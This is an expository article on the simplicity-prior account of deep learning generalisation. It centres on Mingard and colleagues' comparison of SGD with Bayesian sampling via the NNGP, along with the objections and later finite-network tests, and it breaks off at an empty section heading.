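# "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?" by Mingard and colleagues, and the simplicity-prior account of deep learning

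## Why random weights tend to give simple functions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training fits the weights to a set of examples, and the network generalises if it then predicts well on examples outside that set. The simplicity-prior account of deep learning is one explanation of why networks generalise. On this account, a network with random weights is far more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complicated one, and training mostly preserves that tendency. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) is the central test of the account. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on small batches of examples.

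The simplicity-prior account tries to explain why overparameterised networks, which have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, generalise well. Classical learning theory guarantees good generalisation when the set of functions a model can compute is small relative to the data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this helps little with modern networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then on a copy with random labels. With the same training settings, a small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both. Its accuracy on test images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. Weight decay (a penalty on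 large weights) and random cropping of the images raised the 85.75% to at most 89.31%, so these standard remedies for overfitting cannot be the main reason the network generalises.

The network can therefore compute functions that fit the training data but fail to predict unseen labels, and the vast majority of functions that fit are of this kind. For example, there are 128 possible seven-bit inputs and 2^128 ways to label them 0 or 1. If the labels of 64 inputs serve as training data, 2^64 labellings fit them perfectly, and their average accuracy on the other 64 inputs is exactly one half. A learner that picked uniformly among these labellings would do no better than chance on average. A network that does better must have an inductive bias, meaning that something makes it more likely to learn some fitting functions than others. Any such bias assumes something about the data, and Sterkenburg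 (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that an inductive bias leads to successful learning in some circumstances and to failure in others.

The argument of Mingard and colleagues has three premises. The first is that random weights tend to give simple functions. The second is that SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling would if it kept only the weights that fit the training data. The third is that simple functions predict well on real data because the patterns in that data are fairly simple. If all three hold, generalisation comes mostly from the architecture and the way its weights encode functions, and the training method plays a secondary role. The first premise is the easiest to study exactly because it concerns only untrained networks.

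### From weights to functions

The basic terms come from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The parameter-function map takes a setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others. Drawing the weights at random from some distribution, usually a Gaussian, gives each function f a probability P(f). These probabilities form the prior over functions. P(f) is the share of weight space that gives f, weighted by the sampling distribution.

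Now bring in a training set S. Mingard and colleagues use a 0-1 likelihood, which equals 1 if f gives the right label to every example in S and 0 if it makes a single mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every f that fits S, and zero for every other function. Here P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Because P(S) is the same number for each of them, the data eliminate functions without re-ranking the survivors. If f was a thousand times likelier than g before training, and both fit, f is still a thousand times likelier afterwards.

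A simple procedure, usually called guess and check, samples from this posterior. It draws random weights, tests them on S, throws them away if they make any error, and repeats until a draw fits. Each draw fits with probability P(S) and gives a particular fitting function f with probability P(f). The chance that the first success comes on draw k and computes f is (1 − P(S))^(k−1) × P(f). Summing over all k gives P(f)/P(S), which is the posterior. So guess and check has no inductive bias apart from the prior.

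Drawing random weights until the network fits a training set S takes 1/P(S) draws on average, where P(S) is the probability that a single draw fits S. For most real training sets, that is too many to be practical. The number is much smaller when the labels come from a simple rule and the prior strongly favours simple functions. In that case, a few draws may be enough, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026).

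### Kolmogorov complexity and the coding theorem

Whether P(f) is larger for simple functions depends on what "simple" means. The standard theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print the string x. It applies to functions too, since a Boolean function of seven inputs can be written as a string of 128 bits, one output for each combination of inputs in numerical order. The alternating string 0101… has a very short program, but a typical record of 128 coin tosses has none much shorter than itself, because there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, too few for most of the 2^128 possible strings to have a short one. Switching to a different universal computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, which is a serious practical defect.

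Why should simplicity have anything to do with probability? The idea goes back to a theorem of Leonid Levin from the 1970s, which Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, states and extends. Feed a universal computer a random program, one coin toss per bit. The computer must be a prefix machine, on which no complete program is the beginning of another complete program. The chance of tossing a particular program p is then 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length, and these chances add up to at most 1. (On an ordinary machine the sum diverges and there is no probability to speak of.) Write m(x) for the total probability of all programs that print x. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the theorem with its constants explicit:

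c₁ 2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c₂ 2^(−K(x)),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the machine and never on x. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability.

The lower bound follows almost immediately, since the shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)). The upper bound is more surprising, because it means that the countless longer programs that also print x raise m(x) by at most a constant factor. It holds because a probable output always has a short description. Given the probabilities, one can build a code that assigns x a codeword of about log₂(1/m(x)) bits, and a fixed decoder plus that codeword is a program for x. So K(x) exceeds log₂(1/m(x)) by at most a constant.

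### A weaker bound for ordinary maps

Levin's theorem does not apply directly to P(f), because a neural network is not a universal computer and its weights are not programs. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a counterpart to the theorem's upper bound on probability for any computable map from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs. For a network, the inputs are weight settings, stored at finite precision, and the outputs are functions.

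Their derivation reuses the coding idea. Given the map and the size of its input set, a short program can run through every input, count how often each output occurs, and assign an output x with probability P(x) a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. Probable outputs again get short descriptions for someone who already has the map. If the map takes few bits to describe compared with a typical output, having it in advance makes little difference, and the bound depends on K(x) alone. Networks meet this condition because their map just puts the given weights into a fixed architecture and evaluates it on every input. Describing that procedure takes a number of bits that grows roughly with the logarithm of n, the number of input bits, whereas a typical Boolean function of n bits needs about 2^n.

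Dingle and colleagues add some milder conditions. The map should be nonlinear, with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. It should also not produce mainly pseudorandom strings such as the digits of π, which have short programs but look incompressible to any practical test. They then replace K with K̃, an estimate that a compression algorithm can compute, and arrive at

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b),

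with constants a and b that depend on the map but not on f. (They write b with the opposite sign.) The slope a is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest complexity among them. The default for b is zero, though a small sample usually fixes it better. The bound worked well for RNA folding, a model of circadian rhythms and a model of financial trading.

The inequality is much weaker than Levin's theorem. It gives only an upper bound, so a simple function may still be very improbable. Such cases have limited total probability, because most inputs are complex and *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, a 2020 follow-up, shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. The inequality also assumes that K̃ can replace K, which has worked in practice, and its constants absorb terms whose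 size is unknown except in the limit of very complex outputs.

The most important gap is that the derivation doesn't require a map to be biased. A map that produced every output equally often would satisfy the inequality. Some biased maps also don't favour simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues multiplied random 32-bit inputs by a fixed matrix of random plus and minus ones and replaced each entry of the result by 1 or 0 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, yet an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. The matrix is itself a long random string, and its details determine which outputs are common. When they used matrices with a simple repeating pattern instead, simplicity bias appeared. The example resembles a neural network layer with fixed weights and varying data, whereas in the parameter-function map the weights are random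 and the architecture, which is easy to describe, is fixed. Even so, there is no general rule for which systems will show simplicity bias, as *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* acknowledged in 2024.

### Measured probabilities in a small network

Whether real networks are biased therefore has to be tested by experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. The units were ReLUs, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. This network can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

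If all functions were equally likely, a sample of ten billion would almost certainly never contain the same function twice. Some functions recurred often, and the observed probabilities spanned about ten orders of magnitude, the most that a sample of this size could resolve. Ranked from most to least common, the functions followed a Zipf law with no free parameters, in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r ln 2^128). This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Extended to the last rank, it implies a range of 39 orders of magnitude, a figure that many later accounts repeat. The part of that range beyond the observed ten orders is extrapolated from the formula, which fitted the observed probabilities well.

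They measured complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads through a string and counts the distinct patterns needed to build it. They averaged this count over the string and its reverse, then multiplied by the logarithm of the string's length. Constant strings get a special value (7 for 128 bits). Every function with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the upper limit on P(f) fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect. Other complexity measures, including the size of a minimised Boolean formula for the function, gave similar results.

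The evidence for larger networks is less direct. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how each labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At that scale, no labelling recurs often enough to estimate its probability by counting, so they estimated probabilities from the neural network Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. Labellings that were sensitive to small changes in the images had much lower probability.

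An individual simple function is likelier than an individual complicated one, but random networks may still compute complicated functions most of the time, because there are so many more of them. The theory also gives some reason to expect P(f) to change little as a network grows, once the network is large enough to express every function. If so, this helps explain why adding weights does not ruin generalisation.

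### What can be proved

The coding argument cannot prove that the bias towards simple functions exists, but a proof is possible for very small networks. The simplest case is the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a perceptron has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and no bias term, the constant that many networks add to the sum. Its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian centred on zero. If all seven weights are negative, no input can give a positive sum, so the perceptron outputs 0 everywhere. If any weight is positive, switching on that input alone gives a 1. The all-zero function therefore has probability (1/2)^7, or 1/128. If labellings were drawn uniformly instead, its probability would be 2^(−128), smaller by a factor of about 10^36.

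Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved a general version in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. Let t be the number of inputs that the perceptron labels 1. With n-bit inputs and no bias term, t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1, for any weight distribution that is symmetric under flipping the sign of each weight. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. For example, with two-bit inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, t is 0 if both weights are negative, 1 if only the smaller is positive, 2 if only the larger is positive, and 3 if both are positive. The four sign patterns are equally likely and each gives a different t, and the same holds for all 2^n sign patterns for any n.

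The bias arises because few functions have extreme values of t. Only one function has t = 0, so it gets all of the 1/128. Seven perceptron functions have t = 1, so they get 1/896 each on average. For each t near 64, a very large number of functions share the same 1/128. This is a bias towards low entropy, meaning an uneven split between 0s and 1s. Entropy is a crude measure of complexity, since the alternating string 0101… is perfectly balanced but very simple. However, there is also a bias towards simplicity within the balanced functions. When Mingard and colleagues sampled perceptrons with t = 64, the seven most common functions were those that copy one input and ignore the other six. The strength of this extra bias depends on the weight distribution, and it was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones.

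Depth strengthens the entropy bias. For infinitely wide ReLU networks without bias terms, the same paper proves that adding a layer never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. In very deep networks of this kind, almost all the probability goes to the two constant functions, which is too strong a bias to be useful. There are exceptions to the usual pattern. If the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, a perceptron without a bias term always gives opposite inputs opposite labels, so its functions are balanced between the two labels, though adding a few hidden layers restores the entropy bias. Some networks with tanh units and large weights show almost no bias.

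De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a different kind of simplicity for wide random ReLU networks that classify strings of n bits. From any string, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. If one flips bits at random, the number of flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n, and simulations put it at about n/3. For strings of 1,000 bits, the lower bound is almost five flips, and changing the label at random takes about 330. A classifier drawn uniformly from all possible ones would need only one flip to reach the nearest change of label, and about two random flips. The networks' labels are more stable because flipping one bit moves the output, before it becomes a 0 or a 1, by at most about 2/√n of its typical size. The total change from k random flips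 grows only as √k, so on a rough calculation it takes at least n/4 of them to carry the output across zero and change the label.

A function can have low Kolmogorov complexity without being insensitive in this way. A short program can compute parity, which reports whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, but flipping any one bit changes its value. De Palma and colleagues conclude that random networks compute parity with a probability exponentially small in n. This is consistent with the inequality of Dingle and colleagues, which only sets an upper bound on probabilities, but it is evidence against the possibility, raised by Valle Pérez and colleagues, that P(f) approximates 2^(−K(f)).

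Recent theory also supports this account. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply one block repeatedly and store their weights at fixed precision. For these networks, the smallest total weight size needed to compute f is proportional to K(f)/log₂ K(f) when K(f) is large. However, the theorem concerns only the network with the smallest total weight size for each function, while P(f) depends on all the networks that compute f. For Gaussian weights, Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that the posterior over functions is unlikely to match the one that a prior of 2^(−K(f)) would give.

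## The 2021 experiment: SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

The second premise of the account is that training preserves the preference of random weights for simple functions. To test it, Mingard and colleagues compared the posterior P_B(f|S) with the optimiser probability P_SGD(f|S), which is the probability that SGD ends at the function f when it starts from random weights and runs until the network fits the training set S. If the initial weights θ have density p(θ), and training from θ ends at f with probability q(f|θ, S), then

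P_SGD(f|S) = ∫ q(f|θ, S) p(θ) dθ.

P_B and P_SGD can differ under these definitions. P_B depends on how much of weight space computes f, while P_SGD depends on how much of it leads to f under training. If the two are close, SGD adds little inductive bias of its own.

### How the comparison works

Mingard and colleagues defined a function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test images, usually 100, because nobody can count functions on all possible images. The tasks had two classes, so with 100 images each function is a string of 100 bits. A large network could produce any of the 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible strings while still fitting the training data.

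To estimate P_SGD(f|S), Mingard and colleagues drew initial weights from a truncated Gaussian, trained the network until the first epoch (full pass through the training data) that ended with no training errors, and recorded the labels it gave the 100 test images. They typically did this between 10^4 and 10^6 times for each experiment and discarded runs that never reached perfect training accuracy. Their estimate is the share of the remaining runs that produced f.

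Estimating P_B by guess and check would take far too long for 10,000 training images, so Mingard and colleagues used the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Each output of a very wide layer is a sum of many small random contributions, so the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the width goes to infinity. The architecture and the distribution of the weights determine the covariance k(x, x′) between the outputs for inputs x and x′. This covariance function, or kernel, describes the random network completely.

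With squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between output and target, the posterior has an exact formula. Code the two classes as −1 and +1, let y be the vector of training labels, K the matrix of covariances between training images, and k_x the vector of covariances between a test image x and the training images. The output for x is then Gaussian with

mean = k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_x.

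Here σ² is the tolerance for misfit on the training data. Mingard and colleagues set it to 0.002. They sampled the outputs for all the test images jointly, converted each output to a label by its sign, and counted how often each string of labels appeared.

Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss instead, which penalises a network for giving low probability to the right label. For these experiments, Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the 0-1 posterior, which has no exact formula. They estimated P(f) and P(S) using expectation propagation, a standard method that approximates a difficult distribution with a Gaussian, and used the ratio to estimate P_B(f|S). These estimates were too low, so they were multiplied by a constant to make them add up to one. The constant was 3.59 for the main network but 1.15 × 10^5 for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. The cross-entropy results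 are therefore better evidence about relative probabilities than about absolute ones.

### The main result

The main case is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. It learned to tell even from odd digits on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. With squared loss and a million samples from each distribution, the average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP posterior. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which held 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each case. Each one's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior.

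Counting the labellings with few errors shows how strong the bias must be. Of the 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings, 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700, or about 1.7 × 10^5, have three errors or fewer. The others outnumber them by a factor of nearly 10^25, so for the low-error labellings to hold most of the probability, they must on average be about 10^25 times as likely as the others.

Any accurate classifier with independent errors would produce this figure, so it is less surprising than it looks. If each image has a 2% chance of a wrong label, the perfect labelling has probability 0.98^100, about 13%, while the labelling with every image wrong has probability 0.02^100, or about 10^(−170). Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were close to independent for both SGD and the NNGP. Multiplying the error rates of individual images reproduced the probabilities of whole labellings.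 The error rates varied by orders of magnitude, and a few hard images accounted for most of the errors. The agreement over 913 functions is therefore largely a result of the same images being hard for both methods, and to a similar degree, which is still a much more detailed match than two similar average errors.

### Other networks and training settings

The correlation held for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), for the recurrent network on film reviews, and for a fully connected network on a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of the image, cut the average error on Fashion-MNIST from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also raised the probability of the best function found, under both the posterior and the optimiser. One would expect this if a better architecture works by improving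 the prior.

The evidence is more limited for data other than images. For the film reviews, a check with squared loss used only 2,200 trained networks, and the functions that both methods found accounted for 54.1% of the posterior probability and 77.0% of the optimiser's probability. For the ionosphere data, the functions found by both accounted for 99.8% of the optimiser's probability but only 43.1% of the posterior probability.

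The match improved with more training data. With squared loss and only 1,000 MNIST images, the functions found by sampling the NNGP held about 40% of the probability of those found by Adagrad, a variant of SGD. Larger training sets concentrated both distributions on fewer functions with lower error and strengthened the correlation between them.

Training settings also affected test error. The table gives average test errors for the main network with cross-entropy loss and 10,000 training images. The posterior is the same in every row, so the prior cannot explain the differences.

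| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

Smaller batches gave lower error here, and a higher learning rate offset much of the effect of a large batch. With squared loss, larger batches did better. Training for another 64 epochs after the network had fitted the data reduced Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought its probabilities closer to the posterior.

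Mingard and colleagues also tried the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with an infinitesimal learning rate. In this limit each weight moves so little that the network's output changes linearly with the weights. The NTK matched SGD less closely than random sampling did, even though it is a theory of gradient descent. Its average error was similar, at 1.69%, but the functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. Two low-error functions that SGD found in about 5% of runs had a probability of at most about 10^(−5) under the NTK, according to Mingard's later thesis (2025), *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*. In the 2021 paper, Mingard and colleagues suggest the infinitesimal learning rate as a possible cause but leave the question open.

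### Why the two might agree

SGD follows the slope of the loss, which has no obvious connection with drawing weights at random. Mingard and colleagues offer an explanation based on two regions of weight space. The first is the set of weights that compute f and fit the data, and its volume under the initial distribution determines P_B(f|S). The second is the basin of attraction of f, the set of starting points from which training ends at f. A function with a larger volume should usually have a larger basin. The shape of the loss surface and the details of the optimiser will disturb this relation, but if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, these effects may be too small to change the overall ranking of functions.

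Mingard and colleagues compare SGD's behavior to the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution. Vastly more genetic sequences fold into some RNA structures than into others. An evolving population tends to reach the common structures first, roughly in proportion to how often random sequences produce them, even if rarer structures would be fitter. The analogy suits these experiments because training stops as soon as the network fits the data. A more familiar argument from physics is that gradient descent with random noise eventually settles into a Bayesian posterior, but that argument applies only once the process reaches a steady state, which may take impossibly long.

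The argument is heuristic and gives no bound on how far a basin can differ from a volume. It also depends on where training starts. If every run began with all weights at zero, for example, there would be no reason to expect P_SGD to resemble the posterior. The argument does predict that the match will get worse when the posterior is less strongly biased.

Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the MNIST training labels, with a test set of 50 images. The functions found by both methods held 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The optimiser could therefore reach nearly every function with high posterior probability, but about three quarters of its runs ended at functions that the Bayesian sampling did not find. Its average error was 13.4%, against 5.80% for the NNGP. With clean labels and the same number of test images, the errors were 2.64%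 for the optimiser and 3.22% for the NNGP.

The result fits the explanation, but it limits the claim that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling to cases where the data and the prior together single out a small set of functions. In other cases, the two can differ greatly, and the optimiser can also generalise better than the sampler. Mingard trained five-layer tanh networks on MNIST with initial weights so large that the prior had little preference for simple functions. Single samples from the corresponding NNGP had an average error of 41.0%, while networks trained with Adam had 9.81%. The mean of the posterior would have given about 10%. Large initial weights spread the posterior widely around its mean, so a single sample often has the wrong sign even where the mean has the right one. Adam behaved as if it had found the mean rather than drawn a sample.

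### Why networks generalise, and how tuning helps

Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises by changing its architecture or training settings. Their answer to the first question is the posterior, which they call the first-order determinant of what SGD finds. Differences between optimisers and batch sizes are second-order effects, which matter for tuning.

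On MNIST the distinction is reasonable. A typical labelling of the test images has an error of 50%, and every optimiser in the table gets below 3%, so whatever accounts for the fall from 50% to 3% is common to all of them. Plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at each step, also generalises nearly as well as SGD when it converges, so the noise from small batches cannot be the main cause. But the error in the table varies by a factor of 2.6 under a single posterior, and people care about differences of that size in practice. On a harder task, where much more error remains, the second-order part could be a large share of what needs explaining. Mingard and colleagues expect that the optimiser's bias may be larger there.

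### Small test sets and easy tasks

The method works only if the same labelling turns up repeatedly, which severely limits the size of the test set. Doubling that size roughly squares the number of samples needed. The small test set is not a serious problem for MNIST itself, because a second set of 100 images gave similar results, and because errors are nearly independent, so one can extrapolate from the error rates of single images to larger sets.

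The choice of tasks is more worrying. Labellings recur only when the network makes few errors, so Mingard and colleagues reduced each image collection to two classes and prepared the film reviews in a way that kept some functions frequent enough to count. These tasks give a strongly concentrated posterior, which is exactly when the paper's own explanation predicts a good match. The design therefore tends to select examples that favour the hypothesis. The experiment with random labels is valuable partly because it avoids this selection, and it showed a poor match.

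A million training runs are also too few to measure the probabilities of functions much rarer than one in a million. The estimates of P_B span hundreds of orders of magnitude, from the perfect labelling to the one with every image wrong, but there are no measurements of P_SGD over that range. The claim that P_SGD falls exponentially in the same way is a conjecture, as the paper acknowledges. This hardly matters for the average error on clean data, because frequent functions dominate that average. It matters more when many rare functions together hold most of the probability, as they did for SGD with the noisy labels.

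### Does the comparison leave out feature learning?

The most important objection is to the NNGP itself. A network's hidden layers turn each input into a set of internal values, or features, from which the last layer computes the output. Training usually changes these features to suit the task. Mingard illustrates the benefit with a five-layer convolutional network on the full MNIST data. When the hidden layers stayed at their random initial values, the last layer needed about 1,000 features to fit the training set, and test accuracy reached 95%. When all layers could change, 20 features were enough to fit the training set.

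In the infinite-width limit that defines the NNGP, fitting the data leaves the distribution of the hidden weights unchanged, so the NNGP predicts with fixed features. If SGD matches the NNGP on MNIST, one explanation is that the task does not require much feature learning. The match may then be weak evidence about networks whose success depends on feature learning.

The 2021 paper contains a partial reply. For the small network with seven binary inputs, Mingard and colleagues could sample the posterior directly, with no infinite-width approximation. They trained on 32 of the 128 inputs and drew random weights 10^10 times. SGD's probabilities were of the same order of magnitude as the sampled ones, although with cross-entropy loss SGD roughly doubled the probability of the most likely function. This shows that the match is not merely a product of the NNGP approximation, but the evidence covers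 only a very small network and fairly simple target functions.

The same Oxford group later largely conceded the objection for the NNGP. In his thesis, Mingard writes that the match requires the weights in all layers but the last to stay close to their initial values, and measurements of the MNIST network confirm that its features hardly changed. He then repeated the comparison with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the features did change. The overall accuracies were close, apparently 83.9% for the NNGP and 85.3% for the trained network (the thesis prints these figures as error rates), but the two methods often failed on different images. The NNGP misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained network. Mingard concludes that P(f) is "not sufficient to understand generalisation". The result also shows why similar average errors are weak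 evidence that two learners have the same bias.

Training set size affects when the difference appears. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared networks with their own NTKs, which also have fixed features. Some of their targets were staircase functions, sums of products in which each term builds on earlier ones, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. On these targets, the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernels' with more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its kernel improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 examples. Most of the 2021 image experiments used 10,000 examples or fewer, and their images were easier than CIFAR-10's, so the training sets may have been too small for feature learning to make much difference.

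It does not follow that feature learning is the real explanation of generalisation. The same study measured how much features changed during training and found that most of the standard measures could not distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on shuffled ones. Features can change a great deal without becoming useful, and can even become worse, as Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) show in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*. They wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of each MNIST training image, and a random label into the same pixels of each test image. A network that trained all its layers came to rely on those pixels and generalised poorly, while a network that trained only its last layer used the whole image and did better. On this evidence, feature learning is a further inductive bias that suits only some tasks, and one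 still has to explain why it suits so many real ones.

There is also a reply that saves the Bayesian picture while giving up the infinite-width approximation. Fixed features are a property of the NNGP limit, and the posterior of a finite network need not have them. If one draws random weights and keeps only those that fit the data, one selects hidden layers as well as last layers, and the selected hidden layers may be unusually well suited to the task. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, analyse this for networks with one hidden layer. They use Langevin training, which is gradient descent on the whole training set with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. As the step size goes to zero, the weights settle into a Bayesian posterior whose density is proportional to

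p(θ) × exp(−E(θ)/(2κ²)),

where p(θ) is a Gaussian prior, E(θ) is the mean squared error on the training data and κ sets the noise level.

This posterior does learn features, and it starts abruptly. Networks with 512 hidden units were trained on sparse parity, where the label is the parity of a few chosen input bits. Below a critical number of examples, the hidden weights pointed in all directions equally, as in the prior. Above it, a few units aligned strongly with the relevant bits while most stayed near their initial state, and the test error dropped quickly. The transition disappears in the NNGP limit of the same model.

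A learner can therefore be exactly Bayesian and still learn features, and the objection applies more to the comparator used in 2021 than to the idea of a posterior over functions. However, Langevin training samples from the posterior by design, so its behaviour is not evidence that ordinary SGD, with a finite learning rate and early stopping, does the same in a finite network.

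## Later tests in finite networks: does random sampling match gradient descent?

The 2021 image experiments used an infinite-width approximation to the posterior. Later researchers sampled the weights of finite networks directly, usually with very small training sets because guess and check is impractical for larger ones. Mingard and colleagues had compared the probabilities of individual functions. Most of the later work makes a coarser comparison, testing whether random weights that happen to fit the training data match the average test accuracy of trained ones.

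In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues found that random sampling can match gradient descent. They tested guess and check with uniformly random weights, as well as a search method that never computes a gradient. With few training examples, both reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. To explain this, they proposed that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume, which they called the volume hypothesis.

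The volume hypothesis concerns only average accuracy, so it is weaker than the 2021 claim. It is also less well defined, because the volume of weight settings that generalise well depends on the test data as well as the architecture. For this reason, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* treats the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a rival explanation.

### A better starting point for SGD

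Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. In one task, networks had to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart after seeing 16 MNIST images. Peleg and Hein used each method to find 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that classified every training image correctly. When they drew each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%.

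Guess and check did not benefit from the change, because multiplying a layer's weights in this ReLU network by a positive constant multiplies the outputs by the same constant and leaves the predicted class the same. The scale does affect SGD, because large weights give large outputs, which make the cross-entropy loss almost zero as soon as the labels are right. The gradients then become tiny and SGD practically stops, often with the boundary between the classes close to some training images. When the initial weights are smaller, SGD keeps changing them after it has fitted the labels, which increases the margin, the distance between the boundary and the training images. The networks with larger margins also predicted better.

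Peleg and Hein then started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. These networks made no training errors, yet further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. Cross-entropy loss still varies among functions that make no training errors, whereas the 0-1 likelihood is the same for all of them. On this task, the functions that SGD tends to reach take up only a small part of the space of weights that fit the training data.

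Guess and check had an error of 17.2%, against 3.7% for SGD. Some of this gap may come from comparing SGD with single sampled networks. With only 16 images the posterior is broad, so a vote among many sampled networks could do much better than a typical one, as the posterior mean did for Mingard's tanh networks with large initial weights.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at most 32 training images. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width made almost no difference to guess and check. The probability that a random draw fits the training data hardly changed either. These results agree with the expectation that P(f) changes little once a network is large enough, but they also mean the prior cannot explain why wider networks trained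 with SGD generalised better in these experiments.

Chiang and colleagues had concluded that width does help random sampling. They compared networks at equal loss, after dividing the outputs by a product of the layers' weight norms. Peleg and Hein object that this product is only loosely related to the function a network computes, and that the relation changes with width. When they instead divided by an estimate of how sharply the output responds to the input, the trend reversed. Comparing average accuracy is safer because it doesn't require rescaling the outputs.

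Extra depth made guess and check worse in every case, and either made SGD worse or left it unchanged. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture but do not claim that depth hurts when there is plenty of data.

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results about both width and depth for matrix factorisation, a common test case in the theory of neural networks. The learner must recover an unknown matrix of low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others, from a limited number of measurements. Its estimate is the product of several weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. Their first theorem is that, at a fixed depth, guess and check gets worse as the width grows, until it does no better than chance. Gradient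 descent can still recover the matrix.

The linear case shows why. As the inner dimensions grow, the entries of the random product behave increasingly like independent Gaussian numbers. In the limit, keeping only the draws that match the measured entries gives no information about the others. The NNGP loses its ability to learn features in the same limit, so a wide network's posterior can be useless on a task that gradient descent solves. The 2021 match therefore cannot hold for all wide networks.

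The second theorem shows that, at fixed width, guess and check approaches perfect recovery as depth grows. A long product of random matrices is usually close to rank one after rescaling, because each multiplication stretches some directions more than others and the differences compound. If the target also has rank one, a draw that matches enough measurements must be close to it. Depth helps here because the stronger bias suits the target. Peleg and Hein found the opposite on images, where a bias towards very simple functions need not suit the labels.

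### Counting networks instead of guessing

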